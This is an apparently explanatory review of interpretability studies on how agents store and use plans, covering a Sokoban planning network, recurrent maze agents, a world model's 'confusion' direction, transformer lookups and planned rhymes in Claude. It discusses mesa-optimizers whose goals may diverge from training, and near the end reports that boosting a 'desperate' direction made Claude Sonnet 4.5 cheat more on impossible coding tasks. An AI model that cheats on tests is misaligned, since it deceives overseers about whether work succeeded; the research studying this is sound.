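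In the real network, separate, weaker weights handle turns, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. The nine updates in each move could in principle extend a plan by nine squares, but on one 20 × 20 level the arrows spread only 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in the first four steps.

On that level, a route growing backward from the target reached a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative values then spread back to an earlier junction, and the route grew from there in a different direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive, the network drew its route straight through it.

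They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss 85.1 percent of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9 percent in channels for imminent ones. Backtracking therefore explains most of the sudden losses in plans for distant moves. Plans for imminent moves often weaken for other reasons, which the researchers say include competition between routes and mechanisms that keep boxes from getting stuck.

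### Competition between two routes

Without the wall at d2, the box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes take five pushes and connect on pass 2, so "right" and "down" are both active at a1, but the box can move in only one of those directions.

The weights between channels for different directions are negative, so each direction weakens the others at the same square. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that each new value is 1.3 times the old one minus half of its rival, limited to between 0 and 1:

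| Pass | Down | Right | Down, without competition | Right, without competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When two directions compete for a box, a small lead for one grows over three passes until only that direction remains. Without this competition, both directions reach full strength and the plan contains contradictory moves for the box.

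Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and saw the same pattern. The slightly stronger route suppressed the other within about two steps. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This tests the mechanism directly because it removes only the weights thought to cause the suppression, but the published demonstration uses a single level.

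### Two plans for the same square

Competition creates a problem when a box has to cross the same square twice. Suppose the agent must push a box right from c4 in three moves, then down from c4 several moves later. Both arrows belong to the plan, but the network would lose one if they competed.

The agent avoids this by using separate channels for different time ranges. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Only the short-term channels compete with each other, so the later push down can stay in a long-term channel while "right" is active in a short-term one.

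The long-term channel keeps sending its value to the short-term "down" channel, but the active "right" channel blocks it. Once the box has moved right, the new image triggers weights that erase the arrow for that move. This removes the block, and the push down moves into the short-term channel. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this through the gates, averaging over squares where a box moved right and a push down followed.

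The network holds a particular later move and a known mechanism brings it into use, so this is closer to a stored intention than anything in OpenAI Five's decoders. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, compared with one of the 10 agent-movement channels. That fits the earlier finding that the network mainly plans for the boxes and works out the agent's steps from those plans.

### Where the preference for short routes comes from

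The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so training favours short routes, and the agent usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path channels don't represent route length. The preference for short routes comes from the extension weights, which add squares to every route at about the same speed. A route of 7 pushes that grows from both ends needs about 4 passes to connect, and a route of 13 needs about 7. The short route connects first, and competition then suppresses the longer one.

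To separate the length of a route from how quickly the network completes it, the researchers used a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route from a box to a target. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, with two squares missing from each. A network that compared lengths should have chosen the 7-square route, but this one chose the 13-square route. Both routes reached the target at the same time, but the longer one arrived with higher values because of how the weights extend straight lines. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

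For path optimisation, then, the memory holds the route but not the reason for choosing it. A researcher could rewrite the path channels to send a box the long way round once, but would have to change the weights to make the agent indifferent to distance in general. The agent takes efficient routes, but its hidden state has no element that "optimises the path", which is what Jaunet and colleagues hoped to find in the Doom agent.

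The evidence for this comes from one handmade level, with plans that the researchers wrote in. A broader test would use ordinary levels without any editing. If the account is right, the weaker weights for turns should sometimes make the agent prefer a longer straight route to a shorter one with many corners.

One of the combined channels may also complicate the account, because removing it made the agent's solutions slightly longer on some levels, according to the notes on individual channels. The notes suggest that this channel also stores alternative routes. If so, removing it may simply have left the agent with fewer routes to choose from. Memory would then affect route length by supplying candidates, while the weights would still determine which one the agent takes.

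### Scaling the weights for larger boards

The account of the weights also explains why the agent fails on some larger levels. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it can solve some larger levels when the researchers replace its fixed-size final layers with a small probe, which picks the same action as those layers 77.9 percent of the time. With this change, it solved the 20 × 20 backtracking level but failed on the 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions. In the path channels, the plan grew weaker with distance and faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

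If each new square kept 85 percent of the previous square's value, an arrow 15 squares away would have only 9 percent of the original strength. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, which in this example would raise 85 percent to 102 percent and stop the plan from fading. The agent then solved the 40 × 40 version and zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where the limit had been 15 × 15. At 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, with values changing erratically from step to step.

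The repair's success is good evidence that fading caused the failure, but weaker evidence that the plan extension weights alone were responsible, because the researchers scaled all the weights that maintain the hidden state. When they scaled only the weights of the path channels, the repair worked less well.

### Whether the agent is an internal optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer and say its existence shows that such agents can arise. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who worried that a mesa-optimizer's goal might differ from the one rewarded in training.

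The researchers justify the label by identifying the parts of a planning program inside the network. The path channels represent plans, and the extension weights act as a model of how boxes move. The values in the channels help to determine which plan survives, so the researchers treat them as a counterpart to a value function, which estimates how good each option is. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they call the values "sort of a value function".

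In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They defined search as comparing the predicted outcomes of several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The later work suggests that they could not find a separate value for each plan because the "value" is spread along the arrows of each route.

It also shows several candidate routes in the memory at once, which answers part of the earlier doubt. It is harder to accept that the agent evaluates them. On the level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, the agent chose a plan that would lose at least 0.6 points more, so it was not selecting the plan with the best predicted outcome. But breadth-first search, which explores outward one step at a time, also finds short routes by stopping at the first one to reach the goal, and computer scientists call that a search. The agent fits this broader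 meaning much better than the 2024 definition.

A reader of *Pacing outside the box* asked whether the agent used its extra thinking time to search or just to process the image more elaborately, as a deeper network would. The weights show that the extra passes lengthen routes, cut off dead ends and settle conflicts. This is more specific than "processing the image", but the network does it by repeatedly applying the same small filters, so search and image processing are not really alternatives here.

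The label can also apply to very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the start of the research that led to the Sokoban work. Its network solves mazes that have only one path between any two points. It does this by marking dead ends and spreading the marks back to the junctions. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says the network's range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems.

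The Sokoban agent does more than this because it has to choose among routes, but its goal of putting boxes on targets is similarly narrow. The only mismatch with its reward that the researchers report is that its plans ignore length, which they consider harmless. The agent is thus useful for studying how a network might search, but it offers little evidence about the more worrying case of a network pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

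### Manual labels and a single architecture

The labels took a lot of human work. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried several standard tools for automatically finding the important parts of a network, including network pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, but none worked well on this agent.

AI agents may take over some of this work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a test in which a team of six AI agents investigated whether a trained Sokoban player forms internal plans. The team was not given the paper by Bush and colleagues, whose findings were divided into 11 parts for scoring. It recovered an average of 75.8 percent of them over three runs. The team was better at finding what the player's memory represents than at changing that memory to control behaviour, and it missed the finding that plans grow from both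 ends.

The team had no web access, but its language models may have encountered the paper in training. Two other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent, so recall alone probably doesn't explain the result. Even so, the idea that plans grow from both ends is central to the account of path channels, and an automated analysis that missed it would also fail to explain why the agent prefers short routes.

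The account explains the route of a single box much better than the order in which the agent works on all four. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which reduces the total distance. The path channels contain a route for each box, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how or when the network decides to switch. They also can't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it picks.

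The researchers reverse-engineered only one network. They say they can't prove that the results hold for any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by reward in this way, but they are fairly confident, because networks trained independently for several papers perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time. Other architectures may well differ. The DRC applies the same weights at every square, so once it has learned to extend an arrow in one place, it can do so everywhere. An ordinary LSTM or GRU would have to learn this separately for each part of the board, and it might store a route in a quite different form.

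## Agents whose behaviour follows patterns across the whole memory

An ordinary GRU has no grid on which to lay out a route, so it may store a learned route only as a pattern across many elements. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), Jin Li, Yue Wu and colleagues looked for such patterns and found that an agent's memory settles into a repeating loop once the agent has learned its way around.

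Their maze agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and see only the 3 × 3 squares around them. In each trial, an agent attempts the same maze repeatedly. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it found earlier to take a shorter path. Other agents play arcade-style games from Procgen, which generates levels automatically. The agents' networks include simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design that also carries a state forward. Li and colleagues trained some agents with PPO, a standard method that traces errors back through the network, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that score well.

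### A loop the memory returns to

Once an agent has settled on a route, its hidden state goes through almost the same sequence of values on every attempt. Plotted in two or three dimensions, the sequence forms a closed loop. If nearby states also move toward the loop, it is a limit cycle. Similarly, a motorised marble running round a circular groove slides back and carries on if someone nudges it up the side.

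To test for this, the researchers ran each agent twice from almost the same state, with a tiny disturbance in one run, and measured the gap δ between the runs. Their stability measure is the average change in log δ per step. The intermediate gaps cancel, so over K steps it is roughly

λ = (1/K) log(δ_K / δ₀)

A negative λ means the disturbance dies out, and a positive λ means it grows. If the disturbance shrinks by 1 percent per step, λ is about −0.01, and only 0.004 percent of the disturbance is left after 1,000 steps. Trained agents mostly had a negative λ in all three combinations of task, network and training method for which the paper shows results. Networks with random weights had a positive λ.

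A memory that settled at a single point would also score below zero, so a negative score does not by itself indicate a loop. The comparison with random networks also depends on the size of the random weights, because disturbances die out without any training if the weights are small enough.

Two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, were partial exceptions, because the memory often took much longer to approach a stable pattern after a disturbance. Both games have enemies or prey that move on their own, so the agent has to keep reacting and can't just repeat a route.

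### Whether the resets force the repetition

An agent that takes the same route on every attempt receives the same observations each time. Any memory that gradually forgets will then settle into a repeating cycle, whether or not training shaped it to do so. Suppose one element halves at each step and then adds its input, which is 1 on the first step of every four-step attempt and 0 on the others. If the element starts at 0, it ends the first three attempts at 0.125, 0.133 and 0.133. If it starts at 8, it ends them at 0.625, 0.164 and 0.135. In both cases it soon keeps repeating the values 1.07, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13.

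Li and colleagues point out that their agents keep their memory when an attempt ends, so the resets do not directly restart the loop. This is only a partial answer, because the element in the example also keeps its value between attempts.

In their other, stronger control, they recorded the observations from one settled route and replayed them in a cycle to the same network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, many runs had settled into stable loops, but most of these gave the wrong actions and are called "ghost orbits". In a real maze, the wrong actions would take the agent somewhere else, and the observations would stop repeating. Repeated input alone is therefore not enough to produce a loop that can sustain itself.

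The ghost orbits also show that memory affects the agent's actions. The network received identical observations for 1,000 steps, yet its actions still depended on the random memory state it started from. However, the agent may never reach some of those starting states in play.

The repetition still comes from the resets, and the paper describes this as necessary but not sufficient. It does not establish what happens in tasks without repeated episodes, where a memory might reach a fixed point or never settle.

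Some recurrent networks produce loops without any repeating input. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to judge one noisy signal while ignoring another, then held the input constant. Networks trained by reward often kept oscillating, especially when the signal was ambiguous, while those trained on the correct answers nearly always settled at a fixed point. The reward-trained networks still stored their final choice at a fixed point, so the loops seem to help weigh the evidence rather than remember the decision. Kononov and colleagues also found separate groups of units that were active for opposite signals, so a network can have both loops and specialised units.

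In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated four-legged robot whose LSTM memory moves around a loop as it walks. Pushing the memory along its direction of travel shifted the timing of the gait, while pushing it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the memory's position on the loop helps set the timing of the steps. In the network that coped best with shoves to the robot's body, the memory stopped moving when its sensory input was set to zero, so this loop depends on the body as well as the network.

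Single units can still be important in such a system. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes similar cycles but also uses ablation to identify particular neurons that are critical for recovering from a push.

### Matching routes to memories

Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to test whether the loops reflect the agents' routes. They turned each route into a heat map that is brightest along the path and fades with distance, then compared these maps with the average hidden state of each loop.

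This method finds a weighted sum of the memory elements and a weighted sum of the heat map's squares that rise and fall together as closely as possible across thousands of routes. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. One pair might mostly follow the route's length, and another its direction.

The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7, in mazes and Procgen games, with GRU and Mamba networks, and with both training methods. At a correlation of 0.7, one sum accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Similar routes also had similar average memories. Distances between heat maps correlated with distances between memories at 0.95 for a Mamba maze agent and 0.75 for a GRU agent in the game Jumper.

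As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states for 10,000 routes and adjusted each state only so that an untrained network's readout gave the right action. The correlations dropped sharply after three pairs, probably because of averaging. Averaging along a route removes most of the noise, leaving mainly the shares of steps on which the agent moved up, down, left and right. These four shares add up to 1, so only three can vary independently.

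The control shows that matching actions can't account for ten pairs, but matching observations still might. A real hidden state reflects the agent's current view as well as the past, and similar routes may have similar views. The random states contain no information about what the agent saw. A better control would feed the recorded observations to an untrained recurrent network, much as Wijmans and colleagues led an untrained agent along the blind agent's path.

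### Restoring a route from part of the memory

The most important evidence comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents started with a settled memory. Li and colleagues took the hidden state of a GRU maze agent that had settled on a good route and expressed it in terms of the directions from the correlation analysis. They replaced some of these values with random numbers, converted the result back into a hidden state, and gave the agent this state once, at the start of an episode. They measured how long the agent took to settle on its route.

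| Starting memory | Typical number of steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 |
| Complete settled memory | About 50 |
| Best-aligned directions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 |
| Best-aligned directions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 |

The last two rows are convincing together because the benefit depended on the aligned directions and not on the rest of the memory. The work on blind agents lacked a partial transplant like this one. The transplant also shows that the agent itself can use the stored information, because it involves no separately trained recipient.

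The result links a learned route to a subspace, meaning all the states that can be built from a given set of directions, rather than to individual elements. Suppose a memory has two elements with the values 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent's route depends only on their sum. Randomising their difference might change them to 0.9 and −0.1. Both elements have changed, one even in sign, but the sum is still 0.8, so the agent takes the same route. In the real experiment, each edit could also alter every element.

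The aligned subspace could still contain a few important elements. An analyst could check this by calculating what share of each element's direction lies inside the subspace. These shares add up to the number of directions kept, so with ten directions in a 256-element memory, the average share would be about 4 percent. An element with a share near 100 percent would be worth testing by itself. The paper doesn't report these shares.

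It also doesn't state how many directions the researchers kept, so it's hard to judge how compact the stored route is. If the best-aligned directions also accounted for most of the memory's variation, keeping them would preserve most of the memory and randomising them would destroy most of it, so both results could occur even if the match with routes was irrelevant. Keeping the same number of directions, chosen only for their large variation, would test this. The researchers ran the experiment on only one kind of agent, a GRU maze agent trained with evolution strategies, although they found loops and correlations in many others.

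Faster settling also doesn't show whether the agent recovered a full route or only the location of the goal. To find out, the researchers could take the aligned directions from an agent that had settled on a different route to the same goal. If the recipient then followed the donor's route, the directions would hold more than the goal's location.

### A direction that tracks recent errors

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) tested a single direction in a small version of DreamerV3 with a 256-element GRU memory. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains an agent on imagined sequences from that model. The small version's main task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart.

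The direction tracks what Aadithiyan calls confusion, which means that the model has been surprised on many recent steps. Surprise is the gap between what the model expected and what it infers after a new observation. The running count of surprises is

Cₜ = sₜ + 0.95 sₜ₋₁ + 0.95² sₜ₋₂ + …

where s is 1 on a step with above-median surprise and 0 otherwise. Surprises on the latest three steps add 2.85 to the count. Twenty steps later, the same three surprises add only 1.02.

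The probe that defines the direction was trained only to detect whether current surprise is above the median. Yet this count explains 80 percent of the variation in the probe's score, compared with 52 percent for current surprise alone. The signal could be read about equally well from each 64-element quarter of the memory, so it isn't confined to one quarter, although each could contain just one informative element.

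Aadithiyan then removed the direction from 600 hidden states and compared the effect with that of removing 50 random directions. The probe's score fell by 0.586 on average, while removing random directions changed it by an average of only 0.001. Much of this difference is expected, because the probe measures the same direction that the edit removes, and random directions barely overlap with it. The persistence of the effect is more informative. Without further editing, 81 percent of it remained after one step and 50 percent after ten, so the network itself carried the change forward.

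The edit also flipped 81.7 percent of "routing decisions", which are choices between checking a real observation and trusting the model's imagination. The random directions flipped 24.7 percent on average. These choices depend on whether the probe's score crosses a threshold, not on a trained agent, and the test data came from random actions. The flip rate therefore shows that the edit often moves the score across the threshold, but not that the direction controls an agent's behaviour.

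Copying in the value from a real state with the opposite level of confusion flipped 86.8 percent of decisions, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial value. However, the confusion direction flipped clearly more decisions than random directions in only three of five independently trained models.

Removing the direction had no clear effect on how well the model reconstructed the next observation or on how far its imagined sequences drifted from reality. Higher confusion did correlate with more drift (0.39). The direction therefore indicates when predictions are unreliable but doesn't make them so. Giving less weight to imagined outcomes when confusion was high worsened the model's estimates of future reward.

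The warning is also less useful than one might expect from the flip rate. A threshold on the previous step's surprise worked about as well as the probe for deciding when to check reality on the cart task, and slightly better on a pendulum task. The probe was clearly better only on a task with a jointed arm.

### Directions that move or fail to transfer

Half of the edit to the confusion direction was still readable in the same place after ten steps, but other information moves around the memory. Suppose a network turns the state (a, b) into (−b, a) at every step. After one step, a change to the first element becomes an equal change to the second, so an analyst who watches only the first element will think the change has vanished.

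Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, found a similar effect in a world model of two moving objects. The model's memory has 192 numbers, and they changed an object's velocity by editing the memory once, along four directions. One step later, only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the resulting change in memory, measured by squared length, still lay along those directions. They also calculated where the network's update would carry the four directions, and 86.9 to 97.4 percent of the change lay along the resulting directions. Four random directions would capture about 2 percent.

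No agent acts in this model, but the result matters for tests on agents. If a stored fact moves like this, ablating the same element throughout an episode may miss the fact for most of it. The analyst would have to track the fact and ablate whichever element holds it at each step.

A direction that works on one set of data may also fail on another. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one-time edits to three world models and measured the effect on later predictions. In DreamerV3, restoring the recurrent memory to its unedited value removed most of the lasting effect, which confirms that the memory carries such changes forward. But of 90 combinations of editing method, model and task, 68 did worse on new test data than on the data used to select them, and 25 went from helping to harming. The maze experiment needs a similar check, in which researchers find the aligned directions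 on one set of mazes and test whether they restore routes in another.

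## Transformer agents that look up stored experiences

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a separate entry for each past input and leaves the old entries in place. It chooses an action by looking through the entries and combining them. A recurrent network instead rewrites its whole memory at every step, so a stored fact can move from one group of elements to another.

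The name for this lookup is attention. At each layer, every entry has a key, which determines how well it matches a request, and a value, which is the information it supplies. The current input produces the request, or query. For a query q with d coordinates, the weight on entry i is

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where kᵢ is the entry's key. The weights add up to 1, and the lookup returns the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

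Suppose a maze agent that needs the health pack reaches a junction. It has three entries, d is 4, and a positive value favours turning left:

| Entry | q · k | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health pack, down the left passage | 4 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Armour, down the right passage | 2 | 0.245 | −1 |
| Empty corridor | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

The lookup returns 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, which favours left. If an analyst blocks the first entry, the other two weights rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the result becomes −0.73, which favours right. Blocking an entry therefore also increases the weights of the remaining entries, which may account for part of any change in behaviour.

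If the agent had passed the pack twice, it would have two copies of the first entry, and the lookup would return 0.65. Blocking one copy would only lower this to 0.42, and the agent would still turn left, so a fair test has to block every entry about the pack.

In a transformer, a memory element can be a whole entry or a feature inside one (a direction in the entry's numbers). Whole entries are large. In the network described next, each entry has 512 numbers at each of three layers, so 200 remembered steps contain 307,200 numbers, compared with 128 for the Doom agent's entire memory.

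### Learning a new maze from stored moves

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained small transformers to find a reward in places they had never seen, using only a record of earlier exploration. Each entry describes one move: where the explorer was, what it did, where it ended up and whether it found the reward. A mostly random walk, not the transformer, produced these moves. To choose an action, the transformer receives its current location as a query and uses it to look up entries in the record.

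Unlike most of the agents above, these networks learned by copying the best action rather than from reward. Their weights stayed fixed after training, so anything they learned about a new place had to come from the entries in memory.

One task is a 5 × 5 grid without walls. The other is a tree-shaped maze, in which each place connects back to a parent and forward to a left and a right child. The reward is at the end of one branch. The network identifies each place by a list of 10 numbers, and these lists are new in every test.

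In the grid, the network performed close to its best once the record contained a single encounter with the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout path, the network still took the shortest route in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent by chance.

Fang and Rajan then looked at how the network represents the grid. Its internal values for the 25 squares had no spatial order with one stored move, but formed a rough map with 250. By the second layer, a probe could read the agent's position with an error of less than one square, as well as the angle from the agent to the reward. The same square had similar internal values across environments, even though its 10 input numbers had changed.

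Neighbouring places had similar input numbers by design, so the network's input already contained some information about which places were close together. When the researchers removed this similarity in the tree mazes, a coarse branching structure still appeared, though less clearly.

### Which entries a decision depends on

To find out which entries a decision depends on, Fang and Rajan blocked the query's access to every entry involving a given square, one layer at a time. With 250 moves on 25 squares, each square is the starting point of 10 entries on average, so blocking just one entry would have shown little.

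In the grid, the agent chose worse actions when Fang and Rajan blocked, in the second layer, entries near the agent or near the reward. Blocking entries for the places in between made no difference. They conclude that the network locates the agent and the reward on its map, works out the angle between them, and moves in that direction.

The network also did equally well from squares that the explorer had visited only before finding the reward, which fits this account. An entry written before the explorer found the reward can't contain the direction to it, because each entry can draw only on earlier ones. For those squares, the network must have combined the two locations when it chose the action.

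The tree maze needs a different method. It has 127 places, and in 120 of them the best move is back to the parent. A network that always made this move would be right at 94 percent of places but would never travel down to the reward. The difficult choices are at the six places on the path from the root to the reward, where the network must choose between the left and right child.

At those places, the final layer needed only the entries about the agent's current location. Fang and Rajan then narrowed these entries further. The network chose equally well when it could use only entries for moves along the path to the reward, in either direction, but worse when it could use only entries for moves off that path. A probe could also decode from an entry whether its move was on the path. They conclude that the network tags the entries for moves on the path in advance, and goes back to the parent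 if it finds no tag.

### Why they reject planning and value learning

Fang and Rajan use "path planning" to mean working through the places between the agent and the reward at the moment of decision. The network would have to look up those places to do this, but blocking them had no effect. A separate measure of each memory entry's influence on the chosen action was also high near the agent and the reward and low in between.

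The blocking test is less conclusive than it looks because it removed only one place at one layer. The network may have recovered the same information from neighbouring entries or from another layer. Blocking all the places in between at every layer would be a stricter test.

Standard value learning gives each place a score that falls with the number of moves to the reward:

V = γ^(number of moves)

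A probe could read this score from the grid network, but it read a version based on straight-line distance more accurately. The agent can't move diagonally, so a square two across and two up from the reward is four moves away, the same as a square four across. With γ at 0.8, both have a true value of 0.41, but the straight-line version gives 0.53 to the first and 0.41 to the second. The probe was probably picking up position on the map. In the tree mazes, it could read values reliably only within two or three moves of the reward, too short a range to guide the whole trip.

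### Where a stored route could be

In the grid, the agent's memory may not contain a route. The agent takes an efficient path by working out the right direction at each square, which is enough on a grid without walls. An analyst could change the agent's destination by altering the reward's position on the map, but could not change one later turn, because the memory doesn't contain later turns.

The tree network stores something like a route, in pieces. Each tag helps with one local decision, and the tags at all six places together lead the agent to the reward. The probe's accuracy improved first for entries near the reward and near the root, then in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan interpret this as tags spreading outward from the reward, much as the Sokoban agent's routes grow back from a target. The network therefore does some of the work of planning before it receives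 the query, but their definition of planning excludes this early work.

A tag can appear only in an entry written after the explorer found the reward. This restriction matters less in a tree, which has only one path between any two places, so an explorer leaving the reward has to walk back along the route it needs to remember.

Blocking entries at decision time would miss this earlier processing. A better test would stop entries from attending to one another beyond a certain place on the path, and check whether the agent goes wrong at the places whose tags depend on that link. The paper also doesn't report a test that writes a tag into an entry for the wrong branch and checks whether the agent takes that branch. The evidence that the network uses the tags comes from probes and from restricting what it can look up.

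Fang and Rajan chose the best of their trained networks for each task, so their other networks might solve the tasks differently. However, in tree mazes, a six-layer network also relied on entries near the agent and the reward.

### A planned rhyme in one entry

The clearest case of an edited plan inside a transformer comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into interpretable features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

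The researchers then changed the planned word. In a sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in that word 70 percent of the time. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead naturally to the new ending. They tested the edit at different positions in one example, and it had an effect only at the line break.

Here, a feature inside one entry shapes a whole sequence of later choices. None of the GRU studies has shown this for a single memory element. However, the sequence is only one line long, and nothing in the outside world responds to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

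Later studies disagree about how common such plans are. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models and found that adding a chosen direction to a model's internal values, called steering, could change the rhyme or the answer to a question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the upcoming rhyme in all three model families they tested, but when they swapped internal values between examples, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

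The difference may be largely due to the methods, because pushing activations strongly is more likely than swapping in naturally occurring values to work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this risk for steering.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) attributes a stricter definition of planning to Hanna and Ameisen, in which a representation must cause both the later word and the words that prepare for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Chinese, where many nouns need a particular measure word in front of them. Swapping the features that represent the planned noun was fairly successful at changing the measure word too.

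### Edits to language-model agents

No 2026 study appears to have rewritten a specific plan inside a language-model agent and then tracked the agent carrying out the new plan over many steps. Some studies measure only the intervention's effect on the next action. Others follow later behaviour, but they change something much broader than a plan or use a plan representation that the designers built in.

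Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid where it has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole grid at each move but not its own earlier moves, so the only memory it builds up is the reasoning it writes before acting. The researchers edited its internal values over the last 12 or so tokens (words or parts of words) of that reasoning, then made it choose an action:

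| Change | How often the action became the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the action | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small set of directions | 0% |
| Replace all the values in the window, at the best layer | 20.8% |

Changing the written reasoning worked far better. The researchers added a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that action every time if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6 percent of cases.

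The comparison is not quite fair, because a new sentence affects every layer while each internal edit affected only one. The timing also put the internal edits at a disadvantage, because the model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. By the last 12 tokens, many earlier entries probably supported that action, and the model could still look them up.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that replacing the values at every layer always changed the action where single-layer replacements had failed to. Replacing the values at every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result gives little evidence of where the decision is stored.

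*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed models' internal beliefs about an opponent in repeated games. In about 70 percent of trials, play moved closer to what it would have been if the new belief were true. The paper calls this influence weak. Random changes might move play in that direction about half the time.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, come closest to editing an agent's internal state once and measuring what happens afterward. Their agent, based on Llama-2-7B, carries out science experiments in a text game. At the third step only, they shifted its internal values along a direction that separates successful attempts from failed ones. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percent. If accuracy means tasks completed, that would be about six of the 525 test tasks. They call the result preliminary and report no comparison with a random direction.

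The direction represents success in general, so it can't show that the agent stores a particular plan. It is also unclear how the edit carried over to later steps. If the program kept the edited entries, later steps could look them up. If it reread the transcript at each step, the edit could affect later steps only through the words and actions it had already changed.

A robot model in *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) is designed with a separate representation of its plan. In 38 of 40 layouts, steering the plan made the robot act as commanded more reliably than steering its action output did. This shows that a built-in plan representation can be a good place to intervene, but not that training would produce one in a model that wasn't designed to have it.

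Broader tendencies are easier to change. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt. Strengthening that direction made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" direction made it cheat less often, but neither edit specified how it would cheat.

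In the full paper of the same title, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that these directions mostly reflect the text at the current position and do not by themselves track anyone's emotional state over time. The model can still track it by looking back at earlier positions. An analyst who searched only the latest entry for a "desperate" signal could therefore miss one that the model was using from earlier entries.
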